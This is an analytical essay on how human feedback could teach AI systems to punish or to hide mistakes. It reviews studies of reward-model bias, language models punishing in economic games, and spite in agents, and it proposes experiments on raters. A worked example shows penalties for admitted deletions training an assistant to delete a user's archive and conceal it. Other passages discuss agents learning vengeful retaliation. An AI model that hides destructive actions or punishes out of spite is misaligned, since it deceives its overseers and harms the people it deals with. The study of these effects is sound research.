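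There is better evidence that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher. When the researchers added this phrase to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

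Some penalty for doubt is reasonable, because a correct answer is more useful when stated without doubt. But a wrong answer does less damage if a hedge warns the reader, so a rater who cared about consequences should prefer the hedged version when the answer is wrong. The reward models instead behaved as if ρ were above zero for visible doubt.

Fein and colleagues removed much of this penalty by subtracting the average difference between a reward model's internal activity for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%, so the penalty for doubt was largely a separate component, like the term ρb in the rating model. The same approach failed for the reward models' tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because that tendency was mixed with useful information. Blame might be just as hard to remove, since the things people blame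 an assistant for are often harmful too.

The study also found that several newer reward models overcorrected for length. Their developers had chosen training data to stop them from favouring long answers, but the models then penalised length so much that they sometimes scored short wrong answers above long correct ones.

None of this shows that the raters themselves disliked doubt, because a bias can appear or grow during training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's preferences with those of four reward models and found that the models were more likely than people to favour vague answers and jargon. It also tested language models used as judges, which preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bias can also start with people, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes biases such as risk aversion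 and short-sightedness as likely to affect raters' judgments.

People can respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) studied how often people accepted an AI partner's answers. When the researchers added hedges to every wrong answer and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. When the hedges were based on the AI's own, less accurate estimate of its uncertainty, people also accepted fewer of the correct answers that it hedged (49% instead of 87%), but none of the differences in this version were statistically significant.

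The people in that study may not have been punishing the AI for its doubts, because a hedge is meant to make people rely less on an answer. But if a developer treated acceptance as a reward, the AI would lose points for a warning that had helped its partner. It could then learn to stop giving warnings, even if people had acted sensibly and had no wish to punish it.

Expressing doubt is also only partly comparable to the admission in the archive case. Raters have more to blame in "I deleted your files", which reports a breach, than in "I'm not sure", which leaves open whether anything went wrong. They could therefore penalise an admission more than a hedge, unless they give credit for honesty.

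### Learning from angry responders

Unlike the studies of reward models, an early simulation with the ultimatum game followed the penalty through to the behaviour of a trained system, though in a very simple setting. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) trained artificial proposers against a computer model of a human responder. The simulated responder accepted an offer if it rated the offer as better than expected. The researchers represented negative emotions such as anger by making losses weigh more heavily in the responder's decisions, and positive emotions by making losses weigh less.

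Each proposer could offer 0% to 100% of the money, in steps of 10%. It estimated what each offer would earn by counting how often the responder had accepted and rejected it, then usually chose the most profitable offer while still trying others. Proposers learned to offer about 50% to a neutral responder, 60% to one in a negative state, and 40% to one in a positive state.

The proposers learned from the angry responder's rejections to give away more than half of the money, rather than to split it fairly, because they had to offer that much to avoid rejection. If rating works similarly, an assistant trained by angry raters might learn to satisfy their anger, for example with long apologies, instead of preventing the harm that provoked it.

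The simulation shows that this can happen, but not that it happens with real raters. The responder was a formula, and the proposers were far simpler than language models. Each proposer also faced a responder in only one emotional state, so none had to learn to recognise a responder's mood.

### A penalty that ignores the outcome and still helps

Li and Shi tested a penalty that looks retributive at first, because it does not depend on whether the model completes its task. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on TerminalBench, where the model carries out tasks by entering real commands on a computer. They used a fixed set of rules to check each command and subtract points for destructive ones, such as those that delete a whole directory. The model earned a separate reward for completing the task. For comparison, they trained the same model on the task reward alone.

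Across five training runs of each kind, the model trained with the penalty averaged 0.66 violations per task, and the model trained without it averaged 3.71. Success rates were low for both, at about 10% with the penalty and 12% without. The model trained with the penalty issued about 13 productive commands per task, compared with about four for the other model, so it had not simply become passive.

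These results need confirmation. Li and Shi acknowledge that the model rarely solved the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would work as well on a more capable model. They also say that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which makes independent replication more valuable.

The penalty applies whether or not the agent completes the task, but it still reflects consequences, since a deleted directory is a loss to its owner either way. Li and Shi chose the penalty because they expected it to produce agents that people could safely use, and their method phases it out once the agent reliably follows the rules. A retributive rater would have no reason to phase it out, because they would think a destructive command deserves the same penalty even if such commands had become rare.

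Other parts of the method also aim at correction. The agent gains points for correct actions, such as checking a condition before it acts, and the reward for completing the task gives it a reason to keep working. In a separate test with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because the agent could avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Someone who only wanted to penalize violations would accept that result.

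A retributive rater who subtracted the same points for the same commands would have trained the same agent. The penalty worked well partly because the rules applied to the commands themselves, so the agent could not avoid it by leaving a deletion out of its report. A rater who reads just the final answer can penalise only the deletions that the assistant admits.

The rating model shows how much this difference can matter. Add answer D, in which the assistant leaves the archive alone but tidies only half of the folder (h = 0.5, b = 0). With equal starting odds, β = 0.5 and a penalty of 1.5 points, the trained assistant would produce the three answers in these proportions:

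| What the penalty applies to | A: deletes, repairs and reports | B: deletes and hides it | D: leaves the archive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Admitted deletions | 6% | 25% | 69% |
| All deletions | 8% | 2% | 90% |

Even the penalty for admitted deletions makes the assistant leave the archive alone more often. Deletions fall from 69% of answers to 31%, but hidden deletions double and make up four-fifths of the deletions that remain. A developer who counted only total deletions might conclude that the penalty had worked.

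## Whether models trained on such feedback become punitive themselves

An assistant penalized for deleting an archive learns about handling archives, but it doesn't learn to punish, however vindictive the rater was, because it didn't punish anyone. To teach punishment, raters have to judge outputs in which the model itself punishes someone or recommends punishment.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its orders. A supplier has delivered late once, apologised and offered a discount. In one transcript, the agent takes the discount and keeps ordering. In another, it cancels the contract and buys the same parts elsewhere at a higher price. A rater who thinks the supplier deserved to be punished may prefer the cancellation, and training on that preference then makes cancellations more likely. A developer could get the same result without any ratings by training the agent to imitate purchasing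 managers who drop suppliers in anger.

### The argument about spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes ill will towards everyone, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness, which they also call retributivism. A vengeful agent values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent that punishes only to get better behaviour later is not spiteful in this sense, however harsh its punishments are.

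Many retributivists would object to this classification because they believe punishment must be proportionate, so they would stop punishing at a point where a spiteful agent would continue. An AI system that had the same restraint would be less dangerous than one that enjoyed a rival's losses.

The main worry is that spite makes destructive conflict more attractive. Suppose two agents can settle a dispute and get 5 each, or fight, which leaves the stronger agent with 4 and the other with 1. If the stronger agent cares only about its own share, it settles. If it is spiteful, it also subtracts the other's share multiplied by some weight k, so settling is worth 5 − 5k and fighting is worth 4 − k. It then prefers to fight whenever k is above 0.25. For a vengeful agent, k would be zero until that agent blamed the other for something.

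Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce such a preference:

- **Commitment.** Others give way to an agent that they expect to retaliate at any cost, so training that rewards success in bargaining could favour spite. This resembles the evolutionary explanation of human anger.
- **Competition.** If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, hurting a rival is as good as scoring. An agent that gives up 1 point to cost its rival 3 turns a 5–6 defeat into a 4–3 win.
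- **Learning from people.** A model may imitate people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, or infer from people's choices that they value retaliation.
- **Faulty generalisation.** A model may learn to punish where punishment is useful and then do it elsewhere.

Human ratings would make a model punitive mainly through the third route, even if the people involved are not vengeful. Negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain. A model trained on their choices could come to treat the other side's loss as a goal.

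The last route could make punishments excessive as well as misplaced. Suppose the agents in a training environment all cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If nobody betrays anyone, the punishment never happens, and nothing in training corrects its severity. A general wish to harm cheaters may also be simpler for a model to learn than a calculation of when punishing them is worthwhile.

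### Doubts about removing spite

Macé and colleagues propose filtering out human feedback that could select for spite. They also suggest telling the people who provide demonstrations what kind of behaviour to show, and choosing agents by their absolute scores instead of their rank.

A filter needs some way to recognise spite. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, but acknowledge that good tests for telling this from spite do not yet exist. The cancelled contract could be revenge or a sensible policy towards unreliable suppliers. Removing every vote for cancelling would train an agent that puts up with anything, but keeping every vote with a plausible practical justification would filter out little, since people can find one for almost any retaliation.

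A less spiteful system might also be easier to exploit, because rivals who don't fear retaliation can offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the system is or may already have committed to a strategy. The first reason also limits the commitment route, since spite that nobody can detect wins no concessions. Both claims can hold if agents get to know each other during training but meet strangers afterwards.

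They also doubt whether developers could shape the final goals of a system whose alignment had failed, the case where they think reducing spite would matter most. Overall, they consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm. Their argument is theoretical and does not establish whether actual models behave spitefully.

### How language models respond to unfair offers

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six language models in both roles of the ultimatum game, with sums from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model what it would offer and what minimum share it would accept, repeating each version of the question 50 times.

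| Model | Average offer | Average minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |

People often reject offers below 20%. The average minimum acceptable offer was below that for four of the six models, and GPT-5 mini's was about two cents out of $10. Mistral 7B's was close to an equal split.

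These are stated minimums, not actual rejections, and the averages combine decisions the models made for themselves with advice to a human player. The minimums also varied widely between situations. The smaller Llama model usually set a minimum of at least half, but set a very low one when it played for itself against another AI. DeepSeek's minimum fell by about 6.6 percentage points each time the sum grew tenfold, as expected if it weighed the money lost by rejecting an offer, whereas the larger Llama model's minimum rose slightly.

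Newer models mostly accept what they are offered. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes a small check on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.2, with ten simulated games per condition. Three of the four had acceptance rates of at least 80% in nearly every condition, and usually 100%. The fourth model's rate fell as low as 30%, but this happened in games where the researchers had given the proposer selfless beliefs. Those rejections don't look much like punishment for greed, although these proposers were not always generous.

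A model's offers are weaker evidence of whether it would punish, because they depend partly on whether it predicts a rejection. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that only five of ten models consistently offered more when the other player could reject the offer than when the other player could not.

### Models that punish on behalf of others

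Models looked far more punitive in an experiment reported in *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025). An observer watched one player divide 30 points with another, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the divider's earnings to nothing by giving up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round. The researchers compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, running each model 1,017 times with the human participants' profiles.

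All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rates jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high after that. The models generally responded less to the cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment was more expensive.

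Taking away all 16 points because someone kept one point too many is disproportionate, and the observer met a new pair of players every round, so it gained nothing from deterring this pair. But points are worth nothing to a language model, so its readiness to spend them is weak evidence of a strong motive. The experiment also never varied how much the punishment could benefit anyone else. The punishment may have been retributive, or the models may have been applying a simple rule that unfairness should be punished.

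Asking about emotions made the models punish more. Liu and colleagues conclude that something like an emotional state influenced the decision, and that the models weren't just repeating patterns from their training text. However, a question about feelings could itself prompt a model to respond as an angry person in its training text would. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more unfair offers, as it does in people, and suggests that the models may have learned this from published research on the game.

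The models' own explanations can't settle this question. Araujo and Uhlig found little sign in those explanations that the models were copying the experimental literature, but they warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared how Gemma and Claude models rated motives with how people did, and the bias named in its title would tend to hide a vengeful motive.

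Other models punished in ways that are hard to describe as retribution. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models play in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round and could put some into a shared pot that benefited everyone. Players could then anonymously spend one token to take three from another player. In the human experiments Teo used for comparison, the option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the models, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

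Over the whole game, the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish the players who had contributed most, while the 32-billion model tended to punish those who had contributed least. The models did not seem to take revenge, since how much a model was punished in one round had almost no correlation with how much it punished others in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12). Teo cautions that the choice of targets also changed with the wording of the instructions, and that his software counted some unreadable answers as zero punishment.

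*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) varied whether others would see a simulated observer's decision to punish, which changed the consequences only for the punisher. Observers punished 16% less when nobody else would see their decision. The remaining punishment can't have been meant to impress others, but it could still have been meant to deter. The researchers had also chosen an agent design that reproduced human results, so the simulation is better evidence of how well models imitate people than of how they behave when they aren't set up to do so.

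### Whether human feedback is the cause

A model could be punitive because the text it first learned from contains a lot of revenge, or because raters later rewarded revenge. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare the same model before and after training on human feedback.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF made some models overly generous, but they did not test base models, which have not had such training. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) attributes differences in cooperation between companies' models mainly to RLHF and to training on written principles, also without testing this explanation. If these explanations are right, human feedback has pushed models towards kindness, though a model can be both generous and strict. Mistral 7B, for example, offered 62% on average and demanded 47%.

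Teo compared base and tuned models, and the tuned ones contributed more in the first round. However, he gave the base models an unfinished sentence to complete and asked the tuned models a direct question, so the format may account for some of the difference. His punishment results cover only tuned models.

*Coopshift* (2026) has a better design for finding the cause. It tests seven model families at three stages: the base model, the model after training to imitate example answers, and the model after further training on preferences or rewards. A change that appears only at the last stage cannot come from the base model's training text or the examples. But the study's overall measure is cooperation, and the training method at the last stage varies between families. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) compares base and tuned models in several games, including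 bargaining games. In the bargaining games, players can make further offers after a refusal, so a model may refuse an offer simply to get a better one.

Nobody appears to have shown that human feedback makes a model more willing to punish for no benefit.

### From a rater's vote to a general habit

For feedback to make a model punitive, raters would first have to prefer outputs in which the model punishes pointlessly. Nobody has measured whether they do. People who rejected unfair offers while training an AI to respond to offers gave it examples of such punishment, but those results concern the people's choices, not the behaviour of an AI trained on them.

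The reward model would then have to learn the preference. This is likely if enough raters share it, since reward models have learned other preferences from the same kind of comparison. The policy would also have to adopt it, perhaps despite other training that discourages it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow a written constitution and then rewarded it for breaking some of the rules, and it learned to break them. They did not study punishment, but a written rule against vengefulness might fail in the same way if raters kept rewarding revenge.

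Finally, the habit would have to spread beyond the situations that raters had judged. The best evidence on this comes from research on people. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), 200 participants first responded to ultimatum offers for themselves. They then accepted or rejected offers on behalf of someone called the Teacher, and after each decision they learned what the Teacher would have preferred. Afterwards they played for themselves again.

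Every Teacher tended to reject offers that gave the Teacher too little. Half of the participants had a Teacher who also tended to reject offers that gave the Teacher too much, which people rarely do. These participants became more likely to reject such offers themselves. When the proposer kept 10% and offered them 90%, their rejection rate rose by 15 percentage points more than the other group's.

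In a second experiment, participants received no feedback on the most unequal offers. Those whose Teacher rejected moderately favourable offers still began to reject extremely favourable ones, and the groups differed by 12 points. Participants' choices fitted a model in which they inferred how much the Teacher disliked inequality better than one in which they learned a separate response to each kind of offer. Zhang and colleagues note that they had no group with an indifferent Teacher, so part of the difference may come from the other participants learning to accept favourable offers.

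In the experiments, people learned from feedback to reject offers at a cost to themselves, and they extended this habit to new cases. This doesn't show that feedback can teach vengefulness, because a proposer who gives away 90% has hardly wronged the recipient. An earlier study by the same group, in which people learned to reject more of the offers that left them with too little, is closer to retribution.

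The feedback in these experiments showed which offers the Teacher would reject and how fair the Teacher considered them, but not what the Teacher hoped to achieve by rejecting them. A language model trained on pairwise votes would lack the same information. If raters favored cancelling contracts only to make suppliers deliver on time, the model could learn to cancel contracts and go on to cancel one with a supplier that was about to close down anyway.

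## Tests that separate retribution from concern about consequences

Experiments on punishment vary what a penalty can achieve and test whether people change the penalty in response. Researchers could do the same with ratings, though nobody appears to have run a full experiment like this on people who rate language models.

### A factorial design for ratings

The experiment has to vary three things separately: how blameworthy the output looks, how much harm it does, and whether the rating will affect any future system. In the archive case, the assistant could read the instruction to leave the archive alone and delete files from it anyway, or it could delete the same files because someone had mislabelled the folder. The files could be restored from a backup or lost for good. The developer could train on the rating or discard it. These choices make eight versions, which the researchers assign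 at random.

In a related design, which political scientists and market researchers call a conjoint experiment, people choose between profiles, such as job applicants, whose features the researcher has randomised. As *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains, randomisation makes it possible to estimate how each feature affects people's preferences, and the approach also works with ratings and rankings. The usual estimate, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines, is the average effect of swapping one value of a feature for another across the experiment's mix of other features. For blame, that would be the average number of points it takes off the assistant's rating across both levels of harm and both uses of the rating. This average doesn't show whether blame lowers ratings less when nobody will use them, which is the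 question here.

The transcripts have to match in everything except the features under study. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) presents GenerativeConjoint, an open-source platform that can generate such materials with language models and run the survey. Researchers would still need to check its output, since a model asked to write a more blameworthy assistant may also make it ruder. A separate group could rate each transcript for blame, harm and tone before the main study.

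The Zurich experiment on hidden punishment is a good template for studying raters. Crockett and colleagues collected the other players' decisions in advance, so they could give every punisher the same 54 games without deceiving anyone. Researchers could avoid deceiving raters too, by actually training a small model on one group's ratings and deleting the other group's.

### What each motive predicts

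Let the penalty be the number of points a rater takes off a maximum score of 10. The analysis then fits

penalty = a + b1·blame + b2·harm + b3·used + b4·(blame × used)

where blame, harm and used are each 1 or 0. The constant a is the average penalty for a harmless, blameless output when the developer will delete the rating. The coefficient b1 is the extra penalty for blame when the developer will delete the rating, and b4 is how much this extra penalty grows when the developer will train on it. Blame therefore costs b1 points in the first case and b1 + b4 in the second. The coefficient b2 is the extra penalty for harm, and b3 is the effect of use on the penalty for a blameless output.

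| Motive | b1 (blame) | b2 (harm) | b3 (used) | b4 (blame × used) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Positive | Zero or positive | Zero | Zero |
| Deterrence or correction | Zero | Zero | Zero or positive | Positive |
| Message to the learner | Zero | Zero | Zero or positive | Positive |
| Honest report of quality | Zero or positive | Positive | Zero | Zero |

A retributive rater may base her penalty on harm as well as blame, because she thinks worse damage deserves a heavier penalty. A rater who only wants to change the assistant has no reason to take points off when the developer will delete the rating. When the developer will use it, she may also penalise faults she doesn't blame the assistant for, which makes b3 positive.

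The equation needs one more term, harm × used, to describe that rater correctly. Suppose she takes two points off harmful outputs when the developer will use the rating and none otherwise. Without the extra term, a balanced experiment would estimate both b2 and b3 as 1, and she would wrongly seem to penalise harm even when her rating had no effect.

Single scores suit this test better than pairwise comparisons. The developer uses or deletes a whole comparison, so b3 applies equally to both answers and cancels out. Blame also cancels out if both answers contain the same breach. A pairwise version can still estimate b1 and b4 if only one answer in each pair is blameworthy, but it should randomise which answer comes first. In the survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people choosing between two proposals for regulating AI picked the first one 55.8% of the time. This did not bias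 the estimates, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions.

Suppose that raters deduct an average of 4.0 points from a blameworthy transcript when the developer will use the ratings, and 3.0 points when the developer will delete them. Effects on training can explain the 1.0-point difference, but not the other 3.0 points, which make up 75% of the original deduction.

That percentage applies to the whole penalty, including any points raters would have taken off a blameless transcript. If the blameless version loses 1.0 point in both conditions, then blame adds 3.0 points to the penalty when the developer uses the ratings and 2.0 when it deletes them. In the regression, b1 is 2.0 and b4 is 1.0, so two-thirds of the penalty for blame is unexplained by training.

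The averages also hide differences between raters. The average penalty would fall from 4.0 to 3.0 if every rater reduced it by a quarter, but also if a quarter of them dropped it to zero and the rest kept it at 4.0. To tell these cases apart, researchers need each rater to judge similar transcripts under both conditions, and to judge some of them twice to measure how much the rater's scores vary anyway. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of moral choices about transplant patients, showed people six of the scenarios twice in every session.

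An estimate of b4 close to zero doesn't prove retribution if the study is small. The coefficient is a difference between two differences, so it takes about four times as many ratings to estimate it as precisely as a simple difference between two halves of the sample.

### A rating is also a report

A rater whose task is to measure the quality of an answer should give the same score whether or not anyone will use it. If raters see their task this way, a penalty that stays at 3.0 points after the developer has promised to delete the score may only reflect how bad the answer is. Breaking an instruction makes the answer worse as well as giving raters a reason to blame the assistant, so b1 can be positive even if raters have no wish to punish.

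The simple version of the test fails because of this objection. The 75% in the example is only an upper limit on retribution, and the true share could be zero. Asking raters to ignore quality wouldn't help much, since the scale is for judging quality.

A better remedy is to collect the quality rating separately from the sanction. The rater first scores the answer's quality from 0 to 10, at no cost. She then receives a dollar, which she can keep or spend to sanction the system, at ten cents for each point she takes away. When the developer will use the ratings, those points lower the reward that the output receives in training. Otherwise, they lower a tally that the researchers delete at the end of the session.

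A rater who only wants to report quality has already done so and can keep the dollar in both conditions. A rater who wants to change the assistant may pay when her sanction will affect training, but has no reason to pay to change a tally that the researchers will delete. If a rater pays in both conditions, and pays more when the assistant is to blame, retribution explains her payments much better than it explained the ordinary score. The same regression applies, with the money spent in place of the penalty.

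Some people will use any button the researchers give them. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment*, estimated this tendency separately. Their participants played a prisoner's dilemma and could then pay to reduce their partner's earnings. When both players had cooperated, there was nothing to punish, so the researchers treated any punishment as a general bias, b. After a partner had exploited a cooperative participant, the chance of punishment was

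P + (1 − P) × b

where P is the probability of punishing because of the exploitation. For ratings, suppose that people pay to sanction a faultless transcript 10% of the time and a blameworthy one 37% of the time. Then b is 0.10 and P is 0.30, so blame accounts for somewhat less than the raw 37% suggests.

The costly sanction can miss retribution, which is the opposite of the ordinary score's weakness. Someone who would gladly give a vindictive low mark for free may not pay ten cents to do it. The deleted tally may also feel pointless, since it takes nothing of value from the system. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, researchers varied whether rejecting an unfair offer made the proposer lose his share. People rejected offers least when the proposer kept his share. If raters respond the same way, they may leave the tally alone even though they want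 the assistant to suffer for what it did.

It is difficult to penalize a language model with anything more substantial than a low score. Publishing a record of the model's penalties might embarrass its developer, but it could also deter the developer, so raters might choose it out of concern about consequences. Scores that raters can give without sacrificing anything tend to overstate retribution, while sanctions that require a sacrifice tend to understate it, so a study should report both.

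### Other reasons a penalty might stay the same

Separating the report from the sanction does not address every alternative explanation. Some could make raters look more retributive than they are, while others could hide retribution.

| Alternative explanation | Likely effect on the estimate of retribution | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The rater doubts that anyone will delete her rating | Too high | Let her watch the deletion, and ask afterwards how likely she thought it was that someone would keep the rating |
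| She has a habit of penalising this fault | Too high | Include people who have never rated, and randomise which condition comes first |
| She guesses what the researchers want (a demand effect) | Too high or too low | Give some raters only one condition, with equally prominent notices in both groups |
| She misunderstands how training works | Too high or too low | Explain what a low score does to the model and test her understanding |
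| She wants to send a message | Too high if she thinks someone reads deleted ratings | Offer a separate comment box, and keep deleted ratings from all readers |
| She does not think about effects | Too high | Show some raters both conditions side by side |
| She suspects harm that the transcript does not mention | Too high | Ask another group to estimate the harm in each version |

Raters' disbelief can change the result considerably. Suppose that raters in the example think there is a 30% chance that the developer will secretly keep the "deleted" ratings, and that their penalties rise in a straight line with the chance of use. The penalty is then 4.0 at a probability of 1 and 3.0 at a probability of 0.3. Extending the line to a probability of zero gives a penalty of about 2.6, so the unexplained share falls from 75% to 64%. Researchers could check whether the relationship is a straight line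 by telling a third group that a coin toss will decide whether the developer uses their ratings.

Outside experiments, raters may have only a vague idea of what happens to their feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) recommends telling users whether their feedback will change later answers for them alone or, through retraining, for everyone. It warns that without clear information, people may avoid giving feedback or give meaningless responses.

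Treiman and colleagues saw habit persist after training had stopped, and it could be a particular problem with experienced raters. Habitual penalties should shrink after a break, or when a notice before each transcript reminds the rater how the rating will be used. People who have never rated before should penalise less from the start when the developer will delete their ratings.

The notices can create a demand effect, as the on-screen reminder may have done in the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues. In a study of ratings, both groups should see the same number of notices. One group's notices should state that the developer will train on the rating, and the other group's should state that the developer will delete it.

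Avoiding demand effects and avoiding inattention require opposite designs. A rater who sees both conditions may guess the study's purpose and lower her second score to fit it. A rater who sees only one may never think about what her score will do, as Baron and Ritov found with the chance of detection. Running both designs shows how much the choice of design affects the scores. If raters apply the same penalty even when they see both conditions side by side, inattention is unlikely to explain it.

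Researchers could add a condition in which they tell raters that low marks for reported deletions make the model stop reporting them. For this to be true, they would need to build a small learner that responds this way. A rater who penalises only to reduce deletions should then stop, or even reward the report. A retributive rater may continue penalising, but if she also cares about hidden deletions, she may decide that the damage outweighs what the assistant deserves. Because the test is this demanding, a penalty that persists is stronger evidence of retribution than one that persists when the rating will be deleted.

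In *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, Twardawski and Hilbig (2020) used a game with 238 children aged around ten to distinguish retribution from two forward-looking motives, stopping the offender from doing it again and stopping others from copying the offence. A study of raters could vary whether a score is used to train the model that wrote the transcript, a different model or no model. A rater who penalises equally in the first two conditions but not in the third cares about future behaviour, whichever system produces it.

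#### Messages

A comment box lets a rater tell the developer what was wrong without lowering the score. Some evidence suggests that this reduces punishment. Xiao and Houser (2005), in *Emotion expression in human punishment behavior*, found that people rejected fewer unfair ultimatum offers when they could tell the proposer how they felt. However, a rejection in that game can be a refusal to cooperate as well as a punishment.

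Philippsen and colleagues separated retribution from concern about consequences by letting participants punish after the main game. In their first experiment, 203 people played 20 scored rounds against computer-controlled partners they believed were real people. Half of the participants could show their partner how they felt by choosing from a row of pictures. They punished exploitation slightly less than participants without this option, but sending a message did not come close to replacing punishment.

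The second experiment, with 1,681 people online, tested whether venting alone would reduce punishment. One group sent the partner an emoji, another recorded an emoji privately, and a third did neither. Only emojis sent to the partner reduced punishment for exploitation. Recording feelings privately made people more likely to punish, regardless of what the partner had done, and less cooperative.

Someone should therefore read the comments raters leave in the box, and the researchers should ask about anger only after the rater has chosen her sanction. If raters choose smaller sanctions when they have the comment box, they were probably using part of the penalty to send a message. Any remaining sanction is not necessarily retributive, since people may think that a penalty makes the message more forceful. This is another reason to compare sanctions that will affect training with sanctions that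 won't. The researchers could also show raters that the current model already leaves archives alone, which should reduce any penalty meant to teach it to do so.

#### Suspected harm and dislike of AI

Even when an experiment randomises blame and harm separately, a rater can infer one from the other. If she reads that the assistant ignored an instruction, she may suspect that it also damaged files the transcript doesn't mention. Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, address this problem in studies of voting, where a candidate's other features can change what people assume about the candidate's party. They add one simple experiment that measures how people infer one feature from another.

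For ratings, a second group could read transcripts with the information about harm removed and estimate the harm themselves. Suppose they expect 0.5 more harm from the blameworthy version, on a scale where 0 means no loss and 1 means a lost archive, and b2, the penalty per unit of harm, is 2.0. Suspected harm would then explain 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 of the 2.0 points in b1, the estimated penalty for blame. This holds only if raters react to suspected harm as they do to harm they read about, and if no other difference between the versions affects both suspicion and penalty.

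Dislike of AI is easier to handle. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people who checked labels suggested by an AI, found that those with more negative attitudes to AI changed the labels more often, including some that were right, but were still more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. If a rater takes an extra point off everything an AI produces, that point goes into the constant a and leaves b1 unchanged. Her dislike is a problem only if it makes her harsher on blameworthy outputs in particular. Telling some raters that a human assistant wrote the same transcript would reveal this.

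### Asking raters for their reasons, and timing them

In both the Zurich experiment and *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*, people's stated motives were a poor guide to retribution. Asking raters why they gave a low score may therefore not reveal retribution, although it would be much easier than testing for it. A rater who writes "so that it learns" may believe this and still give the same score when it won't be used for training.

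Explanations are more useful for finding out what a rater understood. If she writes that the labelling guide requires a two-point deduction, or that she assumed the backup had failed, the researchers learn about a rule or a mistake that could look like retribution in the regression. They should ask for the explanation after she has given the score, so that the question doesn't prompt her to look for a respectable reason before scoring.

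Response times are ambiguous evidence of motive, though they seem more objective because most raters don't try to control them. A quick penalty might suggest anger, and a slow one might suggest that the rater worked out its effects. However, people also choose quickly when one option is clearly better, so a fast vote against the archive transcript may only mean that the rater much preferred the other answer. Practice also speeds people up, so a rater who has thought carefully about deletions for a month can apply her conclusion in two seconds.

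Thinking for longer does not necessarily make people more concerned with consequences, since they can use the time to consider how serious the offence was. A penalty that ignores consequences can also be deliberate, although Treiman and colleagues took rejections of unfair offers as a sign of intuition. An experiment that made some raters wait before scoring would at least show whether extra time changes the penalty, but it would still need the used and deleted conditions to show what the change meant.

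### What existing preference data can identify

Developers already have large collections of comparisons, and it would be convenient to estimate retribution from these. But if raters believed that the developer would use all of their ratings, the variable "used" is always 1, and the regression becomes

penalty = (a + b3) + (b1 + b4)·blame + b2·harm

The data can show the sum of b1 and b4 but not either one alone, which statisticians call an identification problem. If blame lowers the score by three points, b1 could be 3 and b4 could be 0, which would fit retribution. But b1 could just as well be 0 and b4 could be 3, as deterrence predicts, or they could be 2 and 1. All three combinations fit every comparison equally well, so collecting a million more comparisons under the same conditions would not help to choose between them.

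Different combinations of retribution and concern about consequences predict different behaviour when a rating's effects change. Raters who want deterrence should stop penalising once they learn that penalties do damage, whereas purely retributive raters should continue. A reward model trained on ratings collected before the change can't predict which will happen.

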